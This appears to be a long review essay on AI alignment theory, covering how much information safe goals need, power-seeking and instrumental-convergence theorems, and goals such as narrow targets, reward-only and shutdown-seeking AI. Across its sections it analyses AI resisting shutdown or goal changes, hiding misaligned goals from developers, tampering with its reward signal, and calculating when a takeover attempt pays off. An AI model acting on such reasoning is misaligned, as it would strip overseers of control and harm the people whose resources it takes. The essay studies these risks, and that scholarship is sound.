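where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the world might turn out to be. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

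D(a ‖ b) = a × log₂(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

The goal must contain at least the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes it needs in reserve.

A simplified version shows where the multiplication comes from. Imagine every possible outcome sorted into a million boxes. After the designers have fixed the AI's goal, the world opens one box at random, and the AI takes whichever outcome in that box its goal ranks highest. One outcome in a hundred is safe, and the designers want the AI to end up with a safe one at least half the time. They can't know which box will open, so they need a goal that ranks the right things highly in boxes all over the collection. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% takes D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) bits for each box:

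0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

For a million boxes, the total is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes. The theorem gives the same figure when the safety threshold is 0.5, the attainability is one in a million, and the value for arbitrary goals is 0.01 (with the half standard deviation included).

This is about as much text as in a short novel. It is only a minimum, and a novel's worth of text about human preferences might contain far less than that amount of information about the right ones. Still, a minimum this small is no obstacle to developers who train language models on a large part of everything people have written.

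The bound grows much faster as outcomes become harder to attain than as safe outcomes become rarer:

| Attainability | Minimum, if arbitrary goals are worth 0.01 | Minimum, if they are worth 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 291 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| One in a thousand trillion | 291 terabytes | 1,100 terabytes |

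If arbitrary goals were ten thousand times worse for people, the information required would less than quadruple. Developers would be unable to supply enough information only if the outcomes were extraordinarily hard to attain or the safe ones were far rarer than anything in the table.

### Whether safe outcomes are that rare

Marklund and colleagues use the coding agent example again to argue that designers could not feasibly write out the outcomes they want. An outcome in that example is the full record of everything that happens afterwards, including every request, piece of data and log. Writing down one such record might take terabytes. Any particular record is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designers would need to write down perhaps millions or billions of alternatives, which could take millions of terabytes or more.

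The first step of this argument overlooks that the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one down. If one record in a hundred is safe, the designers need fewer than seven bits to single out a safe one, however long the records are. For the first factor to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, safe records would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion, which would require almost every detail of the record to matter for safety.

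Extreme rarity is not absurd, however. In the Minecraft world, the chance that a random filling contains a particular 1,000-block house in a given place is 1 in 440 to the power of 1,000. If safety required that house, the first factor would be at most about 4,400 bits, and with an attainability of one in a million the designers would have to supply at most about 550 megabytes. If it required a particular city of a million blocks, they would have to supply up to 550 gigabytes. The things people value have a lot of structure, and structure is exponentially rare among random arrangements. But people would be content with any of an enormous number of different cities, which lowers the figure.

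The standard deviation σ̄ also limits how large the first factor can get. The theorem includes it because some arbitrary goals will turn out better for people than others. If the worlds these goals lead to typically differ in value by even a thousandth of a point on the scale, the first factor can't exceed about 4.5 bits at the same threshold. It can reach terabytes only if practically all of those worlds are equally worthless.

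The second step, about attainability, depends on the theorem's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing how much people like one outcome reveals nothing about how much they would like another. Suppose that each record includes the results of 1,000 coin tosses. No agent can bring about any particular record with a probability above 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000, so the bound rises above 10³⁰⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But people don't care how the coins land. The bound is this large only because the theorem treats the values of two records that differ in one toss as unrelated.

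Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version of the theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. If all the coin-toss histories belong to one cell, and the AI can always reach some history in it, p is 1 and the bound falls to 2.3 bits.

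One argument is that grouping similar outcomes into cells won't help much in practice, because similar outcomes may be about equally attainable in a world without chance. In the extreme case, an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, so the cell is no easier to reach than one of its members, and the bound is as large as before. At the opposite extreme, each outcome in a cell of a million has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The AI can then reach at least one of them about 63% of the time, and the bound is under four bits.

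The truth presumably depends on what people ask for. If no drug can cure a certain cancer, slight variations on a drug won't cure it either, and the argument of Marklund and colleagues is sound. But a modest outcome such as "the electricity supply goes on much as it does now" covers a vast number of possible histories, at least one of which is nearly always within reach. Since the bound depends on the most attainable cell, a single cell like this would make it tiny.

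The second theorem doesn't settle the matter in the optimists' favour either, because it assumes that the grouping is known. Somebody has to tell the AI that the sensor thresholds matter and the coin tosses don't. The theorem doesn't account for this step, which may be the hardest part of the job. So neither version of the bound shows that safe goals are out of reach. To conclude that, one would have to believe that human preferences are so irregular that knowing about some outcomes hardly helps with others.

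Both versions also assume that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. But Marklund and colleagues note in the November paper that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. Human needs fit the world people live in, so at least some good outcomes are easier to achieve than they are in the model.

### Goals that people can correct

Both models begin with a goal that the designers set once and never revise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how the outcome changes if people can replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility it gives people per unit of resources, and recommend a proxy that names the most sensitive attributes. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement are each at 2 and have a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being are each at 6 and have a sensitivity of about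 0.08. The designers' proxy is therefore the right one until all four values reach 5 and the sensitivities are equal. Designers who switch the AI off at that point keep the full utility of 20.

The guarantee holds only if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and doesn't interfere when they change its goal. If it wasted resources, it might ruin diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. The last condition is the most doubtful for a very capable agent because, as Bostrom points out, an agent judges any change of goal by its current goal.

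Marklund and colleagues likewise see promise in letting the AI keep learning what people want, by taking feedback on its actions, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and drawing conclusions from the world around it. This would largely remove the need for reserves. Designers who fix the goal in advance have to prepare for a million boxes, but if the AI can ask questions after the box has opened, they need to describe only what is in that one.

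### Goals pursued only part of the way

The third assumption is that the AI optimises completely, choosing the best possible policy by its own standards. Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker AI can be useful even if its goal contains very little information about human preferences, a result they call Goldilocks' law. Their weaker AI starts from a random choice among the uninformed policies and shifts towards those its goal favours, to a degree set by a number λ, the optimisation pressure. Each policy's probability is multiplied by e^(λ × score), where the score is how good the policy is by the AI's own goal, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

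Suppose, for example, that half of the policies are mediocre, with a score of 0 and a value to people of 0.5. Nearly all the others are good, with a score of 1 and a value of 0.7. One policy in a million exploits a flaw in the goal, which gives it a score of 3 and a value of 0.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average value to people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 |

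Increasing the pressure (λ) helps up to a point, because the goal is a fair guide to how good ordinary policies are. The disastrous policy still has a probability of less than one in a thousand at λ = 3, but by λ = 10 it has nearly all the probability. People who watched the AI improve as λ rose from 0 to 3 would have had little warning of this change.

Goldilocks' law guarantees only that some goal, pursued with some level of pressure, will improve on the contemporary value. The gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right level. It also requires the goal to contain at least a little information about what people want. If the goal were completely unrelated to their preferences, gentle pressure in this model would, on average, neither help nor harm them.

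Developers already limit optimisation in this way. They often penalise a language model for straying too far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. They also train models partly to imitate human actions, and the theorems don't cover goals that judge actions instead of outcomes. After training, developers usually freeze the system, which then isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues grant that their results don't directly apply to such a system. It might still behave as if it were pursuing some outcome, and they leave open the conditions under which it would be safe.

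## Whether most goals give an agent reason to seek power

An AI that wanted only to turn one distant Minecraft block to gold could leave a player's city alone. According to a well-known argument, such cases are exceptions because an agent with almost any goal can do better with more power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. Even an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people would therefore have a reason to take control of what they depend on.

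Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* recounts his conjecture that superintelligent AIs might have an incentive to gain a lot of power to achieve their goals better. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are a standard model of step-by-step choice.) Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. His list includes staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants digits of pi would both get less of what they want if someone switched them off, and both could use more electricity.

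The argument that people would lose out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power would help an agent achieve most of the final goals it might have.
2. Capable agents pursue what helps them achieve their goals.
3. Power is scarce, so what a very capable agent gains, others lose.
4. Therefore people will lose their power to a very capable agent unless its goal happens to protect them.

Few people deny that power is useful for most goals. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even this claim needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that accepting either weakens the case for alarm. Most of the dispute, though, is about whether the usefulness of power means that an agent would seek it.

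### Turner's conjecture and its exceptions

Turner stated the worry as the *Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An optimal policy is the way of acting that best achieves the goal. Turner uses "catastrophe" to mean, roughly, the destruction of people's ability to get what they want.

He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects stay reasonably good as long as they control the future. People with enough energy, time and resources can usually build something good, whereas an agent that valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe could lose everything it valued in a moment. The second is that an agent's only realistic incentive to take control from people is to gain power for its own goal.

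Turner names two kinds of misaligned goal that the conjecture does not cover. If doing nothing is the only optimal policy for a goal, an AI with that goal is useless to its designers but causes no catastrophe. A hostile goal, which Turner calls "evil", does have a catastrophic optimal policy, but the harm is the aim and not a by-product of seeking power. He also allows for accidents, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The word "tend" is therefore important in the conjecture, and Turner does not say how many goals are of the first kind.

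Turner explains why power is scarce by imagining two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are identical, yet they compete, just as two people would if each wanted to drink all the coffee. Ogre needs resources for most of the things it might want to do, and Giant holds some of them. "They can't both be king," Turner writes. Most agents are not pure power maximisers, but he thinks they usually compete for resources in the same way.

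Power is not always scarce, however. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and refuse to give way, as a misaligned AI and humanity often would over land or electricity.

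### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these intuitions with mathematics. A small example illustrates their main idea. Suppose an AI must press one of two buttons. The red button shuts it down permanently. The green button lets it choose one of three activities, A, B or C, to do forever. If the four outcomes get their values at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so three times in four the AI must press the green button to reach the best outcome.

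Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can pick the best of n outcomes gets n ÷ (n + 1) on average. The red button leads only to shutdown, so pressing it leaves the AI with a power of 1/2. Pressing the green button lets the AI choose among three activities, which gives it a power of 3/4. If the green button offered 999 activities, shutdown would be best for only one goal in a thousand.

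The result does not depend on drawing the values at random. Any goal that values the four outcomes differently, say at 10, 7, 4 and 1, has 24 versions if we shuffle those values among the outcomes. The highest value falls on shutdown in six of them and behind the green button in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for any goal, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the action as oppose it. They prove that this holds when the futures available after that action include a copy of those available after the other, given some further conditions on the environment's layout.

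How much an agent cares about the future often matters too. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can take some candy now or wait, and if it waits it can then choose between chocolate and a hug. An agent that cares only about the next moment is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting. An agent that cares mostly about the long run waits two times in three, since two of the three lasting outcomes come after waiting. The same happens in a game with the rules of noughts and crosses but random values for the final positions. At one point in the game, each move that ends it is best for 10% of goals, while the only move that continues it is best for 50%.

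Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost stands in for shutdown. A caught player stays on a single "game over" screen forever, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other states. For most goals defined over these states, a patient agent should avoid the ghosts, even if the goal is nothing like the usual score.

### From keeping options open to taking over

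The two-button case doesn't involve people. The three activities might be knitting, chess and birdwatching, and an AI that presses the green button has harmed nobody. To conclude that people lose their power, one has to add that the AI would resist if people reached for the red button, that it would succeed, and that resisting would involve taking a great deal from them. Turner and colleagues think that agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. But they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

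Even within the mathematics, the more powerful position is not always the better choice. In one counterexample, an agent can go to a place from which it can still reach three final outcomes, or straight to a place from which it can reach only two of those three. The first place gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is the best choice only one time in three, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two shared outcomes.

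The theorem also assumes a fully visible world with a finite number of states, and an agent that maximizes its reward perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the last assumption. They found that many ways of making decisions, including some that are far from optimal, are "retargetable", meaning roughly that someone could aim the same procedure at a range of goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that such decision-makers tend to move to positions with more options.

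In May 2023 Turner himself added a note to his explanation of the original theorem, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that it badly misrepresents what rewards do in training, since a trained system need not pursue its reward at all. *The Veto Variable* defends the theorems, but treats power-seeking as established only for optimal agents, for learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and for small simulated worlds. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

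Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. If the red button led to 97 such states and the green one still led to three activities, the best outcome would lie behind the red button 97 times in 100. Either designers can remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland, which seems too easy, or a sensible AI would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If the second is true, the number of states behind a button is a poor guide to which button an AI will press.

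I think this objection succeeds against any estimate based only on counting states of how likely an AI is to resist shutdown. It is much weaker against Bostrom's informal argument, which starts from goals with some content. A paperclip maximiser would see no paperclips in Dreamland, no matter how many kinds of sheep were there.

### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns a value to each complete way the world could go. The values are independent, have the same mean, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

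The two-button case, where the AI prefers the green button three times in four, is different because the AI gets to choose among A, B and C after pressing it. If a die roll picked the activity instead, the AI would compare shutdown with the average of A, B and C, and the odds would be even. An agent with random desires therefore gains from having more possible outcomes only if it can choose among them.

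Gallow finds three biases in what Sia would choose:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose that two acts have certain results, a third is a coin toss between two results, and all the values come from the same bell curve. Sia chooses each of the certain acts about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. A gamble averages good and bad results, so it is less often the best option (and less often the worst).
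- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose that Sia can keep her desires and then pick prize a or prize b, or change them in a way that will make her pick a. If she keeps them she gets the better of two results, and if she changes them she gets a single result. With three independent values from the same distribution, keeping them is best two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose that Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. She takes the prize on the first day only if she likes it best of the ten, so nine times in ten she waits.

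He finds no general bias towards staying alive, gathering resources, improving technology or becoming smarter. To show that preferring to have more choices later differs from preferring to survive, he gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with the same choice again if she survives. Sia is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. A preference for more choices also wouldn't clearly give Sia a reason to get rid of people. She might have fewer choices in a world without them, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

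Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who is asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

The weak point in Gallow's argument is that Sia's desires have so little structure. If every possible history gets an independent value, an agent that highly values a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other to highly value a world with a million and one. Bostrom worries about goals to have more of something, and extra resources usually help with those. Gallow's result shows that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, we can make only mild predictions about what it will do. The result is weaker evidence about an AI that has learned to want more of something in particular.

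Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the values of any two outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, so a preference for paperclips over staples is as likely as the reverse. The distribution must not rule out any range of utility functions. And the agent must almost certainly value some outcomes more than others. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

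Each position allows an agent to choose from a set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. In the simplest of his four definitions, one position gives an agent more power than another if it allows every lottery the other allows and at least one more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take a small risk to get it.

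On this approach, survival is a convergent goal because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Gallow disagrees because he lets Sia care about the difference between dying and staying alive but idle. The better treatment depends on whether an AI's goals concern its own existence or only the world outside it.

Real options rarely include everything that their rivals offer, since most choices close off something. Tarsney therefore looks for a broader ranking of options by power, and proves that no complete ranking can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. Two kinds of agent would value these options as follows:

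| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the others 1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the others 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Which option gives an agent more useful power depends on its goals. The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one thing it likes.

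The difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as good. Whether an agent would risk an attempt still depends on what it would give up. Suppose that near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the AI expects 0.3 from cooperating with people, it should make the attempt when its chance of success is above about 30%, but if it expects 0.9, the chance needs to be above about 91%.

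Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an AI that has a good chance of overpowering everyone else. Tarsney thinks it may reveal relatively little about AIs in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking more power requires sacrifices and carries risks.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

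Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only this last claim supports the conclusion that people would lose control of their future.

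Thorstad grants that things like money are useful for many goals, but they may not be worth the effort of getting them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. An agent may also have other values that weigh against pursuing something useful. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does seek power may not seek enough to cause a catastrophe. Many people want a salary, but few rob banks, and very few seek permanent control over humanity.

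Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit, but this does not show that the claim is false. The informal argument starts from the prediction that people will build misaligned AIs. Thorstad replies that mild misalignment, as in his green-tea example, is not enough for the argument, and that known training failures are far less severe than it requires.

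He also objects that the formal results concern the wrong claim. Resistance to shutdown matters mainly once an AI is already trying to disempower people, because it affects whether they could stop it. Power in the theorem is also only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

Thorstad argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave or how easily it could have turned out differently. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more shuffles that favour crime, but the existence of those shuffles doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He expects the number of terrible things a reasonably trained superintelligence could do to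 have similarly little effect on its behaviour. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but it assumes that training worked at least moderately well.

A different model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to the case of indifference. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes it as an AI that divides resources among the regions of a universe and adds up the value it places on each region. The AI is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. If people live in that region, they lose what they depend on. Thorstad replies that this adds little to familiar debates about how an agent should trade one value against another. He also objects that models of this kind treat an AI as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against it. But being wise in planning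 does not guarantee that an agent will care about those reasons, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies.

### The defenders' reply

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does not require that most possible goals lead to catastrophe. As Thorstad summarizes it, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. On this argument, *some* misaligned agents will then seek power over people in high-impact ways, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power. The claim Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit is stronger, because it concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents". But Carlsmith's weaker claim makes a later step of the argument harder to support,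 because a few power-seeking systems would have to prevail against people and perhaps against other AIs.

Defenders can also use Thorstad's bank example to support their own view. He refrains from robbing the bank because he values other people. An AI with an indifferent goal has no such value, so only the effort of seeking power, the risk of failure or having no use for more power would hold it back. Carlsmith holds that power is useful "almost by definition", and that an AI misbehaving in pursuit of a problematic objective will therefore generally have an incentive to gain and keep it, other things being equal. That qualification leaves room for goals that an AI can satisfy with few resources, but seeking power might take a very capable AI little effort and carry little risk.

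Ngo and Bales add a reason to doubt that developers would notice misalignment in time. An AI that learned the wrong goal in training, as the coin-collecting agent did, may have an incentive to hide it. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment may escape detection, but sees no good reason to expect it to be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. This disagreement is about what training puts into AI systems, and neither the shuffling of values nor the study of random desires can settle it.

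The two sides also differ over how strong the argument for the danger needs to be. Thorstad wants it to be strong enough to support the policies people base on it. Tarsney, who is unsure how much weight to give the whole case, notes that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". Someone can therefore accept all of Thorstad's objections to the existing proofs and still think the risk is serious, if they have another reason to expect that training will often produce goals that call for a lot of resources and give little weight to people.

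## Misaligned goals that would leave people mostly unaffected

An AI with an indifferent goal endangers people mainly when its goal calls for resources that they need, and some goals call for very little. An AI that wanted only to keep one server cool would be misaligned if its developers had asked for a medical adviser, but it might affect people no more than a thermostat does. Goals like this differ in what limits them:

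| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The AI cares only about the temperature of one server |
| Time | It cares only about what happens in the next hour |
| Quantity | It wants a million paperclips, and any more are worth nothing to it |
| Risk | It prefers a modest sure gain to a gamble on a huge one |
| Activity | It would rather do nothing, or shut down |
| Self-stimulation | It wants only a high reading on its own reward signal |

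All six goals look harmless while things are going well for the AI. Cases are harder when its goal is under threat or when it can't be sure it has succeeded.

### Narrow goals and short horizons

An AI with a narrow goal can still do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that an AI could filter the spam from one email account by shutting down the internet, or cure one patient's cancer by killing her and destroying all her cells.

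A narrow goal also gives people little protection if it has no end date. An AI whose goal is to keep its server cool for ever has to deal with power cuts, wars and an owner who plans to scrap the machine. Controlling the building would help it guard against all of these, and controlling the country would help more.

A short horizon removes that motive. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to begin a plan that takes a year to work, because until then the plan would take effort and produce nothing it values. But a short horizon doesn't prevent harm that serves the AI's goal immediately. If such an AI runs a chemical plant and can raise this hour's output by venting toxic gas, it has no reason to worry about what people will do to it tomorrow. Impatience might also make a dominant AI less willing to spare people.

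The horizon also has to be a strict cut-off, because an AI that only discounts later rewards may still seize a large enough prize. Suppose an AI earns 1 point an hour for ordinary work, but could instead spend 100 hours seizing a prize of a million points. If it counts only the next hour, it keeps working. If it values each hour's rewards at 90% of the previous hour's, ordinary work for ever is worth 10 points to it and the prize is worth 1,000,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 27, so it goes for the prize even though it barely cares about next week.

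### A finite target and the last fraction of a per cent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI with a finite target might never stop gathering resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, gives the example of an AI meant to make ten paperclips. Even after the AI seems to have made them, it gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping.

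An AI with a limited target may keep working after it has almost certainly reached it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment and trace it to three assumptions: the AI maximises expected utility, is never completely certain of any fact about the world, and values nothing except reaching the target. In their example, an AI that needed a thousand paperclips has made a million to be safe and is 99.999% confident of success, but it still has a reason to continue because more work could make success slightly more certain.

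Suppose an AI values success at 1 and failure at 0. Raising its certainty of success from 99.9% to 99.99% increases its expected utility by 0.0009, and raising it again to 99.999% adds 0.00009. Each gain is a tenth of the last but never zero, so an AI with no other use for the world's electricity will use it to keep checking that it has succeeded.

The argument applies fully only to an agent that cares about a single thing. Suppose that each step requires the AI to take over a power station, and that a very small second concern makes it count each takeover as a loss of 0.0001. It would take the first station, which gains it 0.0009, but leave the second alone because the gain would be less than 0.0001.

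The AI might also have something to lose. Suppose that people would resist its attempt to seize the power station, and that if they won they would melt down the paperclips. Trying is then worthwhile only if

(chance of winning) × 0.9999 > 0.999,

which requires a chance above 99.91%. But if people who won would only switch the AI off and leave the paperclips where they were, a failed attempt would cost it nothing, and it would try at any odds. A satiable AI is much safer if people could take away what it already has.

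An AI with a limited goal won't reliably stop once it has met it. One that wants exactly a thousand paperclips has no use for spares, but Goldstein and Robinson note that it could keep recounting the ones it has. They think a deadline may work better, since nothing the AI does afterwards can affect whether it met the target in time. But an AI that was unsure of the date might still carry on.

One contributor to the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 12* objects that sensible minds don't behave like this. The contributor cites the economist Herbert Simon to argue that people "satisfice", meaning they stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough. An AI built this way could accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success, which would remove the pressure towards extreme plans. However, it would also accept a plan to take over the Earth if that were the first good enough plan it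 found.

### An AI that wants only its reward

An AI that cared only about its reward signal might seem the most harmless kind, because it could set the signal to its maximum and lose interest in everything else. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent intervenes in its own reward like this. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) asked whether sufficiently intelligent agents would inevitably find such shortcuts, and used causal diagrams to formalise the problem.

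Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a very advanced agent would have an incentive to intervene in how its reward is provided, and they expect the consequences to be seriously harmful. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

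The agent's past rewards could equally well have depended on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. A curious agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that an agent whose goal is for a camera to see a 1 forever would leave people no energy to live on, assuming that it could gain that much power and would beat people in a direct contest. Holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it would hurt nobody, but the agent could always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere.

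This is the finite-target argument again, but the agent must keep meeting the target forever, so the argument depends on the agent planning far ahead. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six assumptions behind the result, which concerns agents that plan over the long term in an unknown environment. An agent that wanted only the next hour's reward would have little reason to build asteroid defences. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as a possible remedy, along with risk aversion and imitating people, but have concerns about each.

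A commenter on Cohen's essay doubts that a capable agent would take the shortcut to reward. A monk may realise that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, and still refuse them because they would change what he cares about. This is a good reason to doubt that training with rewards produces an AI that wants reward, but it is no reason to worry less about an AI that already wants it.

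### Penalising impact

Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting an AI's effects directly. The AI would have the utility function

U = u − μ × R

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts against it. The designers don't need to list every kind of harm, because R penalises any large change.

Armstrong and Levinstein define impact by comparing the world in which the AI starts up with the world in which it never does. They imagine that the start signal has a tiny chance of failing, so that both worlds are possible. They describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their impact measure, R, is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability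 of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would change many of them.

Their main worry is that there may be no safe setting for μ. Suppose that an AI has three plans, and compare a task that is hard to complete with one that is easy:

| Plan | Success at a hard task | Success at an easy task | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do some useful work | 0.4 | 0.95 | 5 |
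| Take over | 1 | 1 | 10 |

On the hard task, the AI does nothing if μ is above 0.1 and takes over if μ is below 0.1, so designers who gradually lowered μ would see no activity until the AI attempted a takeover. On the easy task, useful work is the AI's best option for any μ between 0.01 and 0.19. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore recommend task goals with a maximum that the AI can approach fairly easily.

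Even an easy task may not keep an AI's impact low. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so every useful action might count as high-impact. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that designers can exempt the effects they want. Suppose the AI's job is to choose the best of a thousand stocks. Its designers compare the world in which it picks the winner with one in which a random choice happened to pick the same winner. The AI can then make its owners rich without penalty, but any other effect it has on the world still counts against it.

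This reply works for jobs with a narrow output that people can check, such as a recommendation. It works less well for an AI that has to move around and deal with people all day. The penalty also doesn't cover a message that the designers have exempted, and that message could be dangerous. Many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact, though Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each one indifferent to what the others do.

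### Wanting to shut down

An AI that preferred to do nothing would be harmless but useless, as Turner recognises in making an exception for inaction. Goldstein and Robinson propose making a similar preference useful by giving an AI the single final goal of shutting down and having people block shutdown until it has done its work. Its developers might lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes. An AI that couldn't break the codes would work to earn access. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, alerting its developers to its new ability.

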